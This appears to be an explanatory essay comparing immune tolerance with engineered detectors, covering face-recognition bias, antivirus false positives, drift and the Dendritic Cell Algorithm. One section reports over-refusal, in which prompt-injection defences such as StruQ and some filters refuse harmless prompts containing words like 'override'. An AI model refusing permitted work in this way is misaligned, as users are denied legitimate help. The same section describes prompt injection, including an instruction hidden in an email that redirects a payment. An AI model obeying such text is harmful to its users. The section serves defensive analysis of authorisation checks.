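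Nüssing, Trapani and Parish (2020), in *Revisiting T Cell Tolerance as a Checkpoint Target for Cancer Immunotherapy*, report that the self-reactive T cells that escape deletion in healthy animals tend to bind their targets weakly. Other restraints usually control these cells, but *The contribution of thymic tolerance to central nervous system autoimmunity* cites the AIRE disease as evidence that those restraints can't fully make up for a defective test. Leaving whole organs out of the test seems more dangerous than testing every organ imperfectly.

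### How an average hides a group

The same thing can happen when engineers test a detector mostly on one part of the protected population. Suppose a company tests an intrusion detector on 10,000 harmless logins, nearly all by staff who work during the day.

| | Harmless logins | Wrongly flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day staff | 9,900 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Night staff | 100 | 20 | 20% |
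| All | 10,000 | 30 | 0.3% |

The detector's overall false-positive rate is low, at 0.3%, but it flags one in five legitimate logins by night staff. If the rate for night staff doubled to 40%, the overall rate would rise to only 0.5%.

In general, if a group makes up a share w of the harmless cases and has a false-positive rate f_1, while everyone else has a rate f_2, then

average false-positive rate = w × f_1 + (1 − w) × f_2

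When w is small, f_1 can be very high without affecting the average much. The average also changes with the mix of people. If half the harmless logins came from night staff, the same detector would have a false-positive rate of about 10%.

Reporting a separate rate for each group only helps if the test includes enough cases from each. With ten night logins instead of 100, the company would have an 11% chance of seeing no false positives among them, assuming the errors were independent. If it saw none, it might conclude that the detector worked perfectly for night staff.

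### McAfee's missing configuration

In April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released an update meant to catch a virus that attacks Windows system files. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010) warned that the update also flagged svchost.exe, a genuine file that Windows needs to run many of its background services. This happened on computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3, many of which crashed or restarted repeatedly after the antivirus program quarantined the file.

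Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout* reports that McAfee had tested the update, but not on this version of Windows together with version 8.7 of its own VirusScan Enterprise. Service Pack 3 was very widely used, so this was not an obscure combination. According to the blog 404 Tech Support, McAfee explained that an engineer had changed the test setup to match a government defence customer's, and nobody had changed it back.

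McAfee said that less than 1% of its corporate customers were affected. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* mentions outside guesses of up to 300,000 computers, which would be about 0.5% of the 60 million business users McAfee said it helped protect. But the failures were concentrated in organisations that used the untested combination. A security expert told Dark Reading that one Swedish telephone company lost the use of 17,000 machines. Technicians had to repair affected machines in person, because computers that keep restarting can't download a correction.

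A single test computer with the missing combination would probably have exposed the error, but adding thousands of computers with other combinations would not have. Software makers can list the configurations their customers use and check that each one appears in the test. Such a list is harder to make for people, who differ in more ways and whose differences aren't labeled the way software versions are.

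### Face recognition

British police search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs, to identify unknown people in crime scene images. The search software, made by Cognitec, compares faces and returns possible matches whose similarity score exceeds a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured how often the software returned the wrong person.

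The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. It searched for them in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. In 3,914 of the searches, the volunteer's picture was not in the database, so any match was a false positive. In another 3,513 searches, the picture was there and the software should have found it.

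| Group | False positives, threshold 0.80 | False positives, threshold 0.85 | Correct matches, threshold 0.80 | Correct matches, threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.7% | 0.2% | 99.0% | 97.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 95.3% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| White women | 0.1% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 96.8% |
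| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false-positive rate was 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The evidence that a large gap exists is much stronger than the evidence for its exact size. The rate for Asian people was 100 times the rate for White people, but the standard error of the rate for White people is as large as the rate itself, so one more false positive in that group could have changed the ratio greatly.

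The overall rate of 2.7% was high enough to attract attention partly because the laboratory had recruited many Asian and Black volunteers. In the 2021 census of England and Wales, about 82% of people were White, 9% Asian and 4% Black. If the volunteers had matched those proportions, with the same rate in each group, the overall rate would have been about 0.7%. The software would have looked about four times better, even though its results for Black women would have been the same.

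The people at risk from these errors are those in the database, because a false match can turn someone with an old custody photograph into a suspect. Most false matches belong to the same demographic group as the person in the searched image, so who becomes a suspect also depends on whose images the police search for. A group with a low error rate can therefore still suffer many of the errors. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches when the laboratory gave every group equal weight, but 9% when it weighted the searches by arrest numbers. White men's share rose from 4% to 29%.

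A higher threshold reduces the gap. In this test, raising it from 0.80 to 0.85 cut false positives for Black women by a factor of eight, while the overall share of correct matches fell by less than two percentage points. At 0.90 the false positives disappeared, but the software found only 83% of the Black men it should have found, compared with 99% of the Asian men.

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs ordered a higher match threshold after learning of the bias in September 2024. The share of searches that produced potential matches dropped from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month. The figures don't show how many of the lost matches were correct. Some were probably errors, but crime-scene images are often lower in quality than the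 laboratory's photographs, so correct matches may score lower and fall below a strict threshold.

Image quality remains a problem. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises a November 2026 inspection in which inspectors found users uploading blurred images and images with several faces. They also reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

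Different software can do much better. The Home Office has bought a replacement made by Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same images in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Over a range of thresholds, the software found every correct match and returned no false ones, for any group. However, the test included only 60 Black women. If the software confused one Black woman in 20 with somebody in the database, a sample of 60 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of those women. The test also used good photographs, so it doesn't show how the software handles bad ones. In a letter published by UK Parliament, one of its committees inferred from a minister's reply that police were still using the old algorithm outside a pilot of the new one.

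Live face recognition compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist, so a false match can lead the police to stop a passer-by. Police guidance suggests that fewer than one in 1,000 people who aren't on the watchlist should trigger an alert. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) estimated that, with a watchlist of 18,000 faces and a threshold of 50, Corsight's system would meet this standard on average, at one in 1,900 people, but would miss it for Black women, at about one in 375.

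At a threshold of 55, the test produced seven false alerts involving three people, none of them White. The laboratory considered the system equitable because the differences between groups were not statistically significant, but the test was too small to show whether the groups' rates were equal. Results from actual use can have the same limitation. POST, the UK Parliament's science research service, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from London's live cameras in 2024–25 were correct. That is an excellent overall result, but ten false alerts are too few to compare groups reliably.

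The problem extends beyond British police software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that differences between demographic groups persisted in NIST's September 2026 results.

### Hate-speech filters

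Social media companies use filters to remove hate speech, partly to protect minorities from abuse. Early research found that these filters often flagged minorities' own posts. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained models on widely used collections of labelled tweets. The models were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was written by an African American or in African American English.

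The labels were part of the cause. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators became less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive. Collecting more tweets in the dialect would not solve the problem if annotators mislabelled those as well. A test using the same labels would miss the problem, because it would count many wrongful flags as correct detections.

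Newer language models can use more context, but they make related mistakes. Dorn, Kezar and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, tested five models on non-derogatory uses of slurs for LGBTQ people. The models did worst when the text suggested that the writer belonged to the group the slur targets. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven moderation systems on more than a million artificial sentences about 125 groups. Some systems flagged slurs even in positive sentences, while others gave more weight to context. One platform may therefore remove a harmless post that another would leave up.

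### Separate thresholds for separate groups

One possible remedy is to give each group its own threshold. In the Cognitec test, raising the threshold to 0.85 for Black women alone would have cut their false-positive rate from 9.9% to 1.2%. Their share of correct matches would have fallen from 99.4% to 98.0%.

Separate score thresholds for different groups can hold everyone to the same standard of proof, though they may seem unfair. A common threshold can also be unfair, because the cost rule for responses depends on the probability that a case is a real threat, and the same score may not indicate the same probability for everyone. If a similarity score of 0.80 is weaker evidence against a Black woman than against a White man, a single threshold lets the police act against Black women on weaker evidence.

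The method requires the operator to know which group each person belongs to. For an unknown suspect in a blurred image, somebody would have to guess and might be wrong. Many people also object to a defence that records their ethnicity or sexuality, even if it does so to protect them. Anti-discrimination laws may forbid decisions that explicitly depend on such characteristics. These objections are much weaker when the groups consist of machines, as when an antivirus program treats two versions of Windows differently.

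Choosing the groups is also difficult. A single threshold for all Black people would treat men and women alike, although nearly all the false positives among them were women. Raising the threshold to 0.85 for Black men would cut their false positives from 0.4% to zero, but would also lower their correct matches from 98.9% to 95.3%. Dividing people into smaller groups avoids this, but soon leaves too few people in each group to measure its error rate. And if one group has a more lenient threshold, attackers have a reason to imitate that group.

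A detector with equal false-positive rates across groups will still differ in precision between groups with different base rates. Equalising precision instead would require different false-positive or detection rates. The false-positive rate is usually more relevant to preventing wrongful responses, but an officer deciding whether to act on a particular alarm needs to know the detector's precision.

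Better software may make separate thresholds unnecessary. If the Idemia results also hold for poor images, most of the reason for using separate thresholds in police searches would disappear.

### When the population changes

Even a test that includes everyone can become outdated, as the immune system's tests do when the body changes. At puberty, for example, males start producing sperm containing proteins that the immune system may not have encountered in childhood. A barrier in the testes helps by keeping most immune cells away from developing sperm. During pregnancy, the fetus makes some of the father's proteins, which the mother's thymus could not have used to test her T cells. The woman who had so many T cells against a male protein after giving birth to a son shows that the immune system can react to such a change without ending the pregnancy.

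The populations that engineered defences protect also change. Customers start shopping abroad, companies install new software, and people start using old insults in a friendly way. Engineers call this drift. A detector can flag more harmless cases because those cases have changed, or miss more threats because the threats have changed. The meaning of the evidence can also change, as when a login from home stops being suspicious because the whole company now works remotely.

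A simple way to detect drift is to count the detector's alarms. If it examines 10,000 harmless cases a day and wrongly flags 1% of them, it should raise about 100 false alarms a day, and chance variation will usually be between 80 and 120. A jump to 150 is therefore a clear warning. But if a group accounts for only 100 of those cases and its false alarm rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the daily total rises by only one. If the group's false alarms are counted separately over 30 days, the same change raises the count from about 30 to about 60, which would stand out.

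More alarms could also mean more attacks, so the operator needs further evidence. The operator can compare incoming data with the training data, for example by comparing the share of logins at each hour of the day. This doesn't require knowing which logins are attacks, so it can give an early warning, but many of the changes it finds will be harmless. Checking a random sample of cases by hand, as some banks do with payments, shows whether the error rates have changed. The sample must include enough cases from small groups, or it will miss drift that affects only them.

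### The risks of updating

If nobody updates a detector after the population changes, it will keep attacking behaviour that has become normal, and it will miss improvements to the software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police database used version 5.5 of the face-recognition software when version 5.9 was available. Cognitec said that its upgrades had greatly reduced the bias, but the laboratory tested only the old version. Updates can also introduce new errors, as happened to McAfee's customers.

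A detector that updates itself can also learn to accept an attack. Suppose a company's detector flags an employee who uploads more than 1.5 times their usual amount of data in a day. A frozen version calculates the usual amount from the first month of records, while a learning version uses the average of the previous 30 days.

An employee moves to a new job and starts uploading twice as much a day as before. The frozen detector flags them every day until somebody intervenes. The learning detector flags them for ten days, until the average has risen enough for it to accept the new amount.

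Suppose a thief takes over an account and increases its uploads by 2% a day. The frozen detector raises an alarm on day 21. The learning detector never does, because no day's upload exceeds about 1.34 times the average of the previous 30 days. The thief reaches ten times the original amount in just under four months.

The company can combine the two approaches by keeping the learning detector and adding a fixed limit of three times the original amount, which would catch the thief on day 56 without flagging the employee in the new job. It could also require someone to approve large changes to what the detector considers normal, and check that each new version still catches a fixed set of known attacks. The fixed limit will eventually need updating too, and an attacker who knows about it can stay just below it. If an honest employee's uploads also grew by 2% a day, no limit or averaging period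 could tell the employee from the thief, because their numbers would be the same.

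## Looking for signs of harm instead of signs of unfamiliarity

An honest employee's uploads may look the same as a thief's, but only the thief's hurt the company. A defence might therefore work better if it looked for harm rather than unusual behaviour. Immunologists have argued for more than thirty years about whether the immune system works this way, and computer scientists have built intrusion detectors that try to detect harm.

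### Foreign but harmless

The immunologist Polly Matzinger abandoned the idea that immunity depends on telling self from nonself, partly because an immune system that attacked everything foreign would attack food and gut bacteria. In *An Innate Sense of Danger*, Matzinger (2002) adds that a breast starts making new proteins when a woman first produces milk, yet her immune system doesn't reject the breast. Puberty and pregnancy raise the same difficulty. Matzinger also asks why healthy people's self-reactive T cells usually do no harm.

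Charles Janeway had already proposed a partial remedy in 1989. T cells depend on antigen-presenting cells, which take up material from their surroundings and display fragments of it. Janeway argued that these cells activate T cells only after detecting the molecular patterns by which the innate immune system recognises microbes. This would explain why food usually causes no reaction and why many vaccines need an adjuvant, an added ingredient that stimulates the immune system. A purified protein carries no microbial pattern, so the adjuvant has to supply the trigger.

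In 1994, Matzinger proposed a rival account, known as danger theory, in which damage triggers the immune response. Antigen-presenting cells respond to alarm signals from the body's own stressed or injured cells. A cell that dies from injury (necrosis) spills its contents into the surrounding tissue, and some of the spilled molecules act as alarm signals. A cell that dies in an orderly way during routine turnover (apoptosis) normally keeps its contents enclosed. A virus that destroys cells would therefore provoke an attack, while a harmless gut bacterium would not.

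Pradeu and Cooper (2012), in *The danger theory*, compare what the three theories predict. The table adds an example of each case.

| Case | Self–nonself | Janeway | Matzinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy tissue of one's own | No response | No response | No response |
| Damaged tissue of one's own | No response | No response | Response |
| Foreign and harmless, without microbial patterns (food) | Response | No response | No response |
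| Foreign and harmless, with microbial patterns (gut bacteria) | Response | Response | No response |
| Foreign and damaging, without microbial patterns (venom) | Response | No response | Response |
| Foreign and damaging, with microbial patterns (an infection) | Response | Response | Response |

Pradeu and Cooper point out that the gut's immune system responds to gut bacteria all the time, in a tightly controlled way. Some of these bacteria provoke a strong response merely by moving to another part of the intestine. They are therefore weaker evidence for Matzinger's theory than they seem, even though they carry microbial patterns and normally do no damage. The theories have also moved closer together. *Decoding the patterns of self and nonself by the innate immune system* (Medzhitov and Janeway, 2002) describes receptors for patterns that mark abnormal self as well as for those that mark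 microbes.

### How dendritic cells connect fragments with damage

Dendritic cells are immune cells that spend the first part of their lives in tissues such as the skin. *Dendritic Cells for Anomaly Detection* (Greensmith, Twycross and Aickelin, 2006) summarises how they work. An immature dendritic cell takes up protein fragments from the surrounding tissue, whatever their source, while receiving signals from dying cells. Once the signals are strong enough, it stops collecting fragments and travels to a lymph node, where it displays them to T cells. If it received mostly danger signals, it becomes fully mature and activates the T cells that recognise those fragments. If it received mostly safe signals, which come from cells dying by apoptosis, it becomes "semi-mature" and suppresses those T cells.

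The fragments were only in the same place at about the same time, and nothing in this process identifies which of them came from the cause of the damage. During a viral infection of the liver, a dendritic cell carries pieces of both the virus and ordinary liver proteins. Matzinger (2022), in *Autoimmunity*, accepts that T cells against both can become active, and that both kinds then kill liver cells.

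The mistaken attack on the liver should end soon after the infection does. The healed liver keeps displaying its own proteins but without any alarm signals, and T cells that recognise a target under those conditions die. T cells against the virus survive as memory cells because the virus is no longer there for them to recognise.

### Objections to danger theory

Pradeu and Cooper's first complaint is that "danger" is too vague to test. Matzinger originally argued that the immune system ignores tumours because they consist of healthy, growing cells that send no alarm signals. Later experiments showed that it attacks tumours and eliminates many. A defender of the theory can reply that tumours must send alarm signals after all, but then the theory is compatible with both results and didn't predict either.

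They prefer the narrower claim that damage triggers immune responses, because experiments can test it. Other researchers have proposed criteria for a genuine damage signal. The molecule must work when highly purified and free of microbes, and at concentrations that occur in the body. Removing it should also stop dead cells from provoking a response. Few candidates meet these criteria. Heat shock proteins, which cells make under stress, were a leading candidate until researchers began to suspect that traces of bacteria in the samples explained their effect, an explanation that would support Janeway instead.

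Some microbial molecules also seem to provoke an immune response when there is no damage. Matzinger and a colleague suggested that microbial patterns and damage signals work the same way, because both expose normally hidden, water-repelling parts of molecules. The two theories would then describe a single mechanism, but Pradeu and Cooper consider the idea speculative.

Another objection is that damage may be the result of an immune response rather than its cause. If every response did damage and all damage triggered a response, no response would ever end. Matzinger replied in a 2022 article that activated antigen-presenting cells die within 3 to 21 days, and that cells killed by the immune system do not activate their replacements. Critics also ask what activates the first immune cells, before they have done any damage. Matzinger now argues that ordinary tissue cells carry many of the detectors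 that researchers once thought only antigen-presenting cells had, so the tissue can signal danger itself. But some of these detectors respond to invading genetic material, which again brings danger theory closer to Janeway's.

Transplants are harder to explain. Matzinger attributed rejection to surgical damage, but the immune system doesn't reject a patient's own tissue when surgeons move it from one part of the body to another. Colonies of the sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri* reject each other without any surgery. Foreignness must therefore matter too. The evidence suggests that damage and microbial patterns help determine when the immune system attacks, while the deletion of self-reactive T cells helps determine what it attacks. In *A Copernican Revolution?*, Vance (2000) finds problems with all of the single-principle theories, because evolution assembled the immune system piece by piece.

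### The Dendritic Cell Algorithm

Engineers can use an idea from biology even if it turns out to be wrong about biology. Aickelin and Cayzer (2002) took this view in *The Danger Theory and Its Application to Artificial Immune Systems*, when they first proposed using danger theory in computing. They wanted an alternative to negative selection, partly because it scales poorly. In *Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection*, Aickelin, Greensmith and Twycross (2013) report Kim and Bentley's estimate that, for 20 minutes of network data, it would take 1,429 years to generate enough detectors to catch 80% of attacks.

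In the body, an alarm signal affects the fragments near a damaged cell, in an area that Aickelin and Cayzer call the danger zone. They suggested that nearness on a computer could mean nearness in time, so the defence would treat whatever was active when the trouble began as suspect. They warned that things inside the zone did not necessarily cause the damage, and noted that some danger, such as the cuts a surgeon makes, needs no response.

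Greensmith and colleagues turned the proposal into the Dendritic Cell Algorithm. It works as follows:

1. Measure the state of the computer at regular intervals and sort the measurements into signals. A PAMP signal, named after Janeway's "pathogen-associated molecular patterns", is a confident sign of an attack. A danger signal is a weaker sign, such as rising processor use. A safe signal indicates normal operation.
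2. Give these signals to a population of artificial cells. Each cell also collects the names of items that are active at the time, such as running programs.
3. In each cell, keep three running totals of the signals, using the weights in the table below.
4. When a cell's migration total passes its threshold, remove the cell from the population and compare its other two totals. If the mature total is higher, mark everything the cell collected with a 1. Otherwise, mark it with a 0.
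5. Score each item by averaging its marks from all the cells that collected it.

| Signal | Weight for migration | Weight for semi-mature | Weight for mature |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAMP | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Danger | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Safe | 2 | 3 | −3 |

Suppose that during one quiet second the PAMP signal is 0, the danger signal is 1 and the safe signal is 4. During one second of an attack, they are 3, 4 and 1. This example leaves out inflammation, a fourth signal that multiplies all three totals by the same factor. It also uses undivided totals, because the published formula divides each total by the sum of its weights, and that sum is zero for the mature total.

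| | Migration | Semi-mature | Mature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quiet second | 9 | 12 | −11 |
| One second of attack | 12 | 3 | 7 |

With a migration threshold of 15, every cell finishes after two seconds. A cell that samples two quiet seconds ends with a mature total of −22 and a semi-mature total of 24, so it marks its items with a 0. A cell that samples two seconds of attack ends with 14 and 6, so it marks its items with a 1. A cell that samples one second of each ends with −4 and 15, and it marks its items with a 0 because the safe signal has the largest weights.

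Suppose three programs are running: a malicious scanner that probes the network, a backup program that happens to start at about the same time, and an email program that runs all day.

| Program | Times collected | Marked 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Backup | 20 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Email | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |

If the operator treats any score above 0.5 as a threat, the backup program is a false positive, flagged only because it ran during an attack. The email program isn't flagged because it also ran during many quiet seconds. If the backup program runs on nights without an attack, its score will fall too, much as T cells that target the liver die off once the liver has healed.

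### A simple rule under an elaborate mechanism

The comparison that each cell makes is simpler than it looks. Let P, D and S be the total PAMP, danger and safe signals that the cell receives. It marks its items with a 1 when the mature total is higher than the semi-mature total, that is, when

2P + D − 3S > 3S

which simplifies to

2P + D > 6S.

This proves that the classification step is linear, meaning it multiplies each signal by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a fixed value. The migration thresholds affect which moments the algorithm adds together, but they don't change the rule.

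*The Dendritic Cell Algorithm for Intrusion Detection* (Gu, Greensmith and Aickelin, 2013) describes the speed of a linear rule as an advantage. But a linear rule can't represent some simple facts. Suppose heavy disk use alone suggests an attack, and so does heavy network use alone, but both together usually mean a backup is running. Any linear rule that flags each one alone will also flag the backup, because adding the second signal only raises the sum.

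In tests summarised by Gu and colleagues, the algorithm classified 99% of cases correctly in a standard collection of about 700 breast tumour records, though many simple methods also do well on that data set. It reached 100% on ping scans, in which an attacker sends short messages to many computers to find out which are switched on. That result required suitable thresholds, and choosing thresholds with knowledge of the answers would make any detector look better than it is.

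A harder test used more than five million data items from a computer whose user was secretly probing other machines. Gu and colleagues describe the detection rate as high and the false-positive rate as low. They also cite a comparison in which the algorithm raised fewer false alarms than self-organising maps, an established method of grouping similar data. These results are encouraging, but readers can't work out the algorithm's precision without a figure for the false-positive rate.

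It's also doubtful how far these tests measured harm. Rising processor use can be a sign of an attack, but a video call also causes it. The safe signal represents steady, predictable behaviour, which amounts to familiarity. Gu and colleagues note that the algorithm needs no training phase, but someone still has to decide which measurements count as dangerous and which as safe. *A Review on Immune-Inspired Node Fault Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* points out that in biology, too, distinguishing danger from non-danger is difficult in much the same way as distinguishing self from nonself.

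### Drivers stopped for unusual journeys

Some current systems act on unfamiliarity without any sign of harm. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a US Border Patrol programme that the Associated Press revealed in 2025. Software analyses licence-plate camera records, labels some vehicles "suspicious" because of their driving patterns, and flags them for officers to pull over. In September 2025, an officer stopped a woman on a road trip through several states and told her that her driving pattern had triggered the stop. The American Civil Liberties Union has listed similar stops in California, Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin. 404 Media reported that the Department of Homeland Security also uses people's "financial activity patterns" to pick them for stops and searches.

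Smugglers may be more likely than other drivers to take a long detour or stay briefly near the border, so these patterns can be evidence of smuggling. But very few drivers are smugglers, and holidays, family emergencies and new jobs also produce unusual journeys, so most people who fit the patterns will probably be innocent. The traveller from Chicago whose bank questioned a payment in Lisbon was also innocent, but a bank can settle the matter with a text message, while a traffic stop puts a driver face to face with an armed officer.

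Police could instead wait for signs of harm, such as a report of a stolen car or dangerous driving. That would spare almost all of these drivers, but it would also miss careful smugglers, who drive normally.

### Filters that react to words

Filters for AI agents make a related mistake. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions for the agent in an email or web page that it will read. Developers can train the model to reject such instructions, using examples labelled as harmless or as attacks, or put a separate filter in front of it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, found that both defences often react to superficial features that attacks tend to share.

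One such feature is vocabulary. Words like "override" and "sudo", a command for running programs with administrator rights, are common in attacks but also in ordinary technical questions. Li and colleagues report that inserting one attack-associated token (a word or part of a word) raised false refusals by up to 50%, but their data support a weaker claim. The largest increase was for a filter called LakeraGuard, which rejected 9.1% of nearly 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of 113 different harmless prompts that each contained three suspicious tokens. Because the two sets differed in more than one word, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inserting a single token.

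A fairer test is to remove the suspicious tokens from the same 113 prompts, which Li and colleagues also did.

| Filter | Harmless prompts rejected with the tokens | Rejected without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The tokens caused up to 30 percentage points of the false refusals. For LakeraGuard they caused only about 11, so most of its errors on these prompts had some other cause.

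Injected instructions usually come after genuine ones, so models can also learn to distrust whatever comes later in a prompt. Li and colleagues put two harmless general-knowledge questions into each prompt. A Llama 3 model trained with a defence called StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without that training, the model refused 0.5% and 4%.

In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested 61 harmless pieces of technical writing that contained phrases such as "override timeout settings". Two undefended models refused none of them. After training with the defences StruQ or SecAlign, the same models refused 25% to 71% of them. These models are tiny by current standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's best agents. The errors are also avoidable, since a newer defence, Meta SecAlign, caused almost no false refusals on a similar model.

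### Judging the action instead of the words

A second paper, *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026), argues that filters of this kind look for harm in the wrong place. A command to delete user account 7731 contains no harmful language. Whether it does harm depends on two facts that aren't in the command: whether the user authorised the agent to delete accounts, and whether the instruction came from the user or from a stranger's web page.

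Li and Zhao write auth(a) for the authority that an action a uses, and A for the authority that the user granted. The action stays within its limits if

auth(a) ⊆ A

which means that everything the action uses is part of the grant. They want a program outside the model to check this before each action, and then to permit the action, narrow it or refer it to a person. The rule is an old one in computer security, where engineers call it least privilege.

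Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the electricity bill in their inbox. The request authorises the agent to read that email and make one payment to the electricity company. If an attacker has hidden an instruction in the email to pay somebody else, the check blocks that payment because the user didn't authorise it, however politely the instruction is phrased. The check doesn't block the payment to the electricity company just because the bill contains the word "override".

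*ToolFence* (2026) describes a system of this type. A language model converts the user's request into a list of permissions for which tools the agent may use, what effects it may have, where each value may come from and how much it may spend. A rule-based program then compares every proposed action with the list, including details such as the recipient of a payment. If a legitimate step needs a missing permission, a separate language model can review the step and add the permission. In one test, the system cut the share of successful attacks from 21.2% to zero, while the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell by 2 percentage points.

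*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) reports similar results for a system called AuthGraph, which cut the attack success rate from 40% to 1% while task completion fell only from 79% to 76%. When the researchers removed the step that checks each tool's name, the attack success rate rose to 21%. Task completion stayed between 76% and 79% whichever checks they removed, so the individual checks blocked little legitimate work.

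A defence that examines actions can still mistake unfamiliarity for harm. Some guards measure how strongly outside content influenced an action and treat strong influence as a sign of attack. But an agent paying an emailed electricity bill has to take the account number from the email, so outside content strongly influences a legitimate payment.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested such guards on 96 variations of 24 cases. They kept the authorised action the same and changed only whether a necessary value came from the user or from a legitimate tool. On average, this harmless change shifted the guard's score more than making the action unauthorised did. Adding a monitor that interprets the content reduced successful attacks from 16% to zero but also reduced task completion from 60% to 28%.

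Authorisation checks depend on somebody stating what the user has authorised. That is easy for paying a single bill but hard for a request like "sort out my trip to Lisbon", which might reasonably include booking a hotel, cancelling a meeting or sharing a passport number. If the permissions are too narrow, the check will block things the user wanted, and if they are too broad, an attacker can still do damage. Li and Zhao list this as an unsolved problem, along with how many wrongful blocks users should have to accept.

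### The costs of waiting for harm

A detector that looks for damage can't act until some damage has occurred, whereas an authorisation check can stop an action before it happens. Suppose malicious software encrypts 50 files a second and the detector needs ten seconds of evidence. The company loses 500 files, which it can restore from a backup. The same delay would be unacceptable for a weapon-spotting camera or an air-defence battery, because the first sign of harm may be somebody's death. These defences have to act on predictions, so they still risk attacking somebody who only looked dangerous.

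Other harms produce no damage for a detector to find. A thief who copies a customer database leaves the original intact, and the company may notice nothing until the data turns up for sale.

Damage shows that something is wrong but not who is responsible. A website may slow down because of an attack or because thousands of genuine customers want concert tickets, and in the second case, blocking the busiest visitors would shut out customers. Damage alone can justify steps that don't depend on knowing who caused it, such as saving a backup copy, but blocking a person or program requires evidence linking them to the damage.

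Signs of harm can also be false. All cells have genes for the chemical messengers that trigger an immune response, and Scientific American's *In Autoimmune Disease, Organs May Lure the Immune System into an Attack* explains that mutations in these genes can make undamaged cells send distress signals. The immune system then attacks healthy tissue. Similarly, a faulty sensor can cause an engineered defence to attack what it should protect, and so can damage done by the defence itself.

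Finally, some destruction is deliberate and legitimate. An administrator who deletes a thousand old accounts produces the same damage signal as an intruder who deletes a thousand current ones, so the detector needs a record of who approved the deletion to tell them apart.

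## Requiring independent confirmation before acting

A defence can require a second piece of evidence before any serious response. T cells follow a rule of this kind, and so do many engineered defences in which a person has to approve what the software proposes. When damage is the first piece of evidence, an administrator's approval is a second piece from a different source.

### The two-signal rule

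In 1970, the immunologists Peter Bretscher and Mel Cohn proposed that a lymphocyte (a B cell or T cell) needs two signals before it attacks. Signal 1 arises when the cell's receptor binds its target, and signal 2 has to come from another cell. Both signals together activate the lymphocyte, but signal 1 alone inactivates it if it lasts long enough.

*The history of the two‐signal model of lymphocyte activation* (Bretscher, 2019) explains how requiring confirmation could separate self from foreign. The idea was that a lymphocyte is activated only if a second one responds to the same substance. The body's own proteins are always present, and new self-reactive cells appear one or a few at a time, so a new self-reactive cell meets its target before there are others to confirm its response, and shuts down. Cells that recognise a microbe can accumulate before the microbe arrives, so there are then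 enough of them to confirm one another's response.

Bretscher found support in an experiment on guinea pigs that made no antibodies against poly-L-lysine, a chain of one repeated amino acid. The same animals did make antibodies against the chain when researchers attached it to a cow protein. Bretscher interpreted this to mean that few of the animals' cells recognised the chain, while many more recognised the combination and could cooperate.

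The same mechanism can also lead to an attack on the wrong target. Experiments by Bill Weigle from 1961 onwards showed that an animal can lose its tolerance of a substance after immunisation with a similar one. On the two-signal account, cells that recognise the unfamiliar part of the new substance supply signal 2 to cells that recognise the familiar part. *Living in a Hostile World* reports that later experiments confirmed the two-signal rule for B cells, which need contact with an activated helper T cell.

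For T cells, the first evidence came from Lafferty and Cunningham in 1975. They mixed lymphocytes with cells from a genetically different animal and found that a strong display of foreign MHC molecules was necessary to provoke an attack but not sufficient. The cells also needed some other property. According to *The Activation and Inactivation of Mature CD4 T cells*, immunologists identified it in the late 1980s as B7, a pair of molecules on antigen-presenting cells that bind to CD28 on the T cell. This second signal is called costimulation. T cells that received signal 1 without it for a day or two became anergic, meaning they no longer responded even when they met their target again. *Selecting costimulatory domains for chimeric antigen receptors* adds that antibodies that block costimulation helped confirm the rule.

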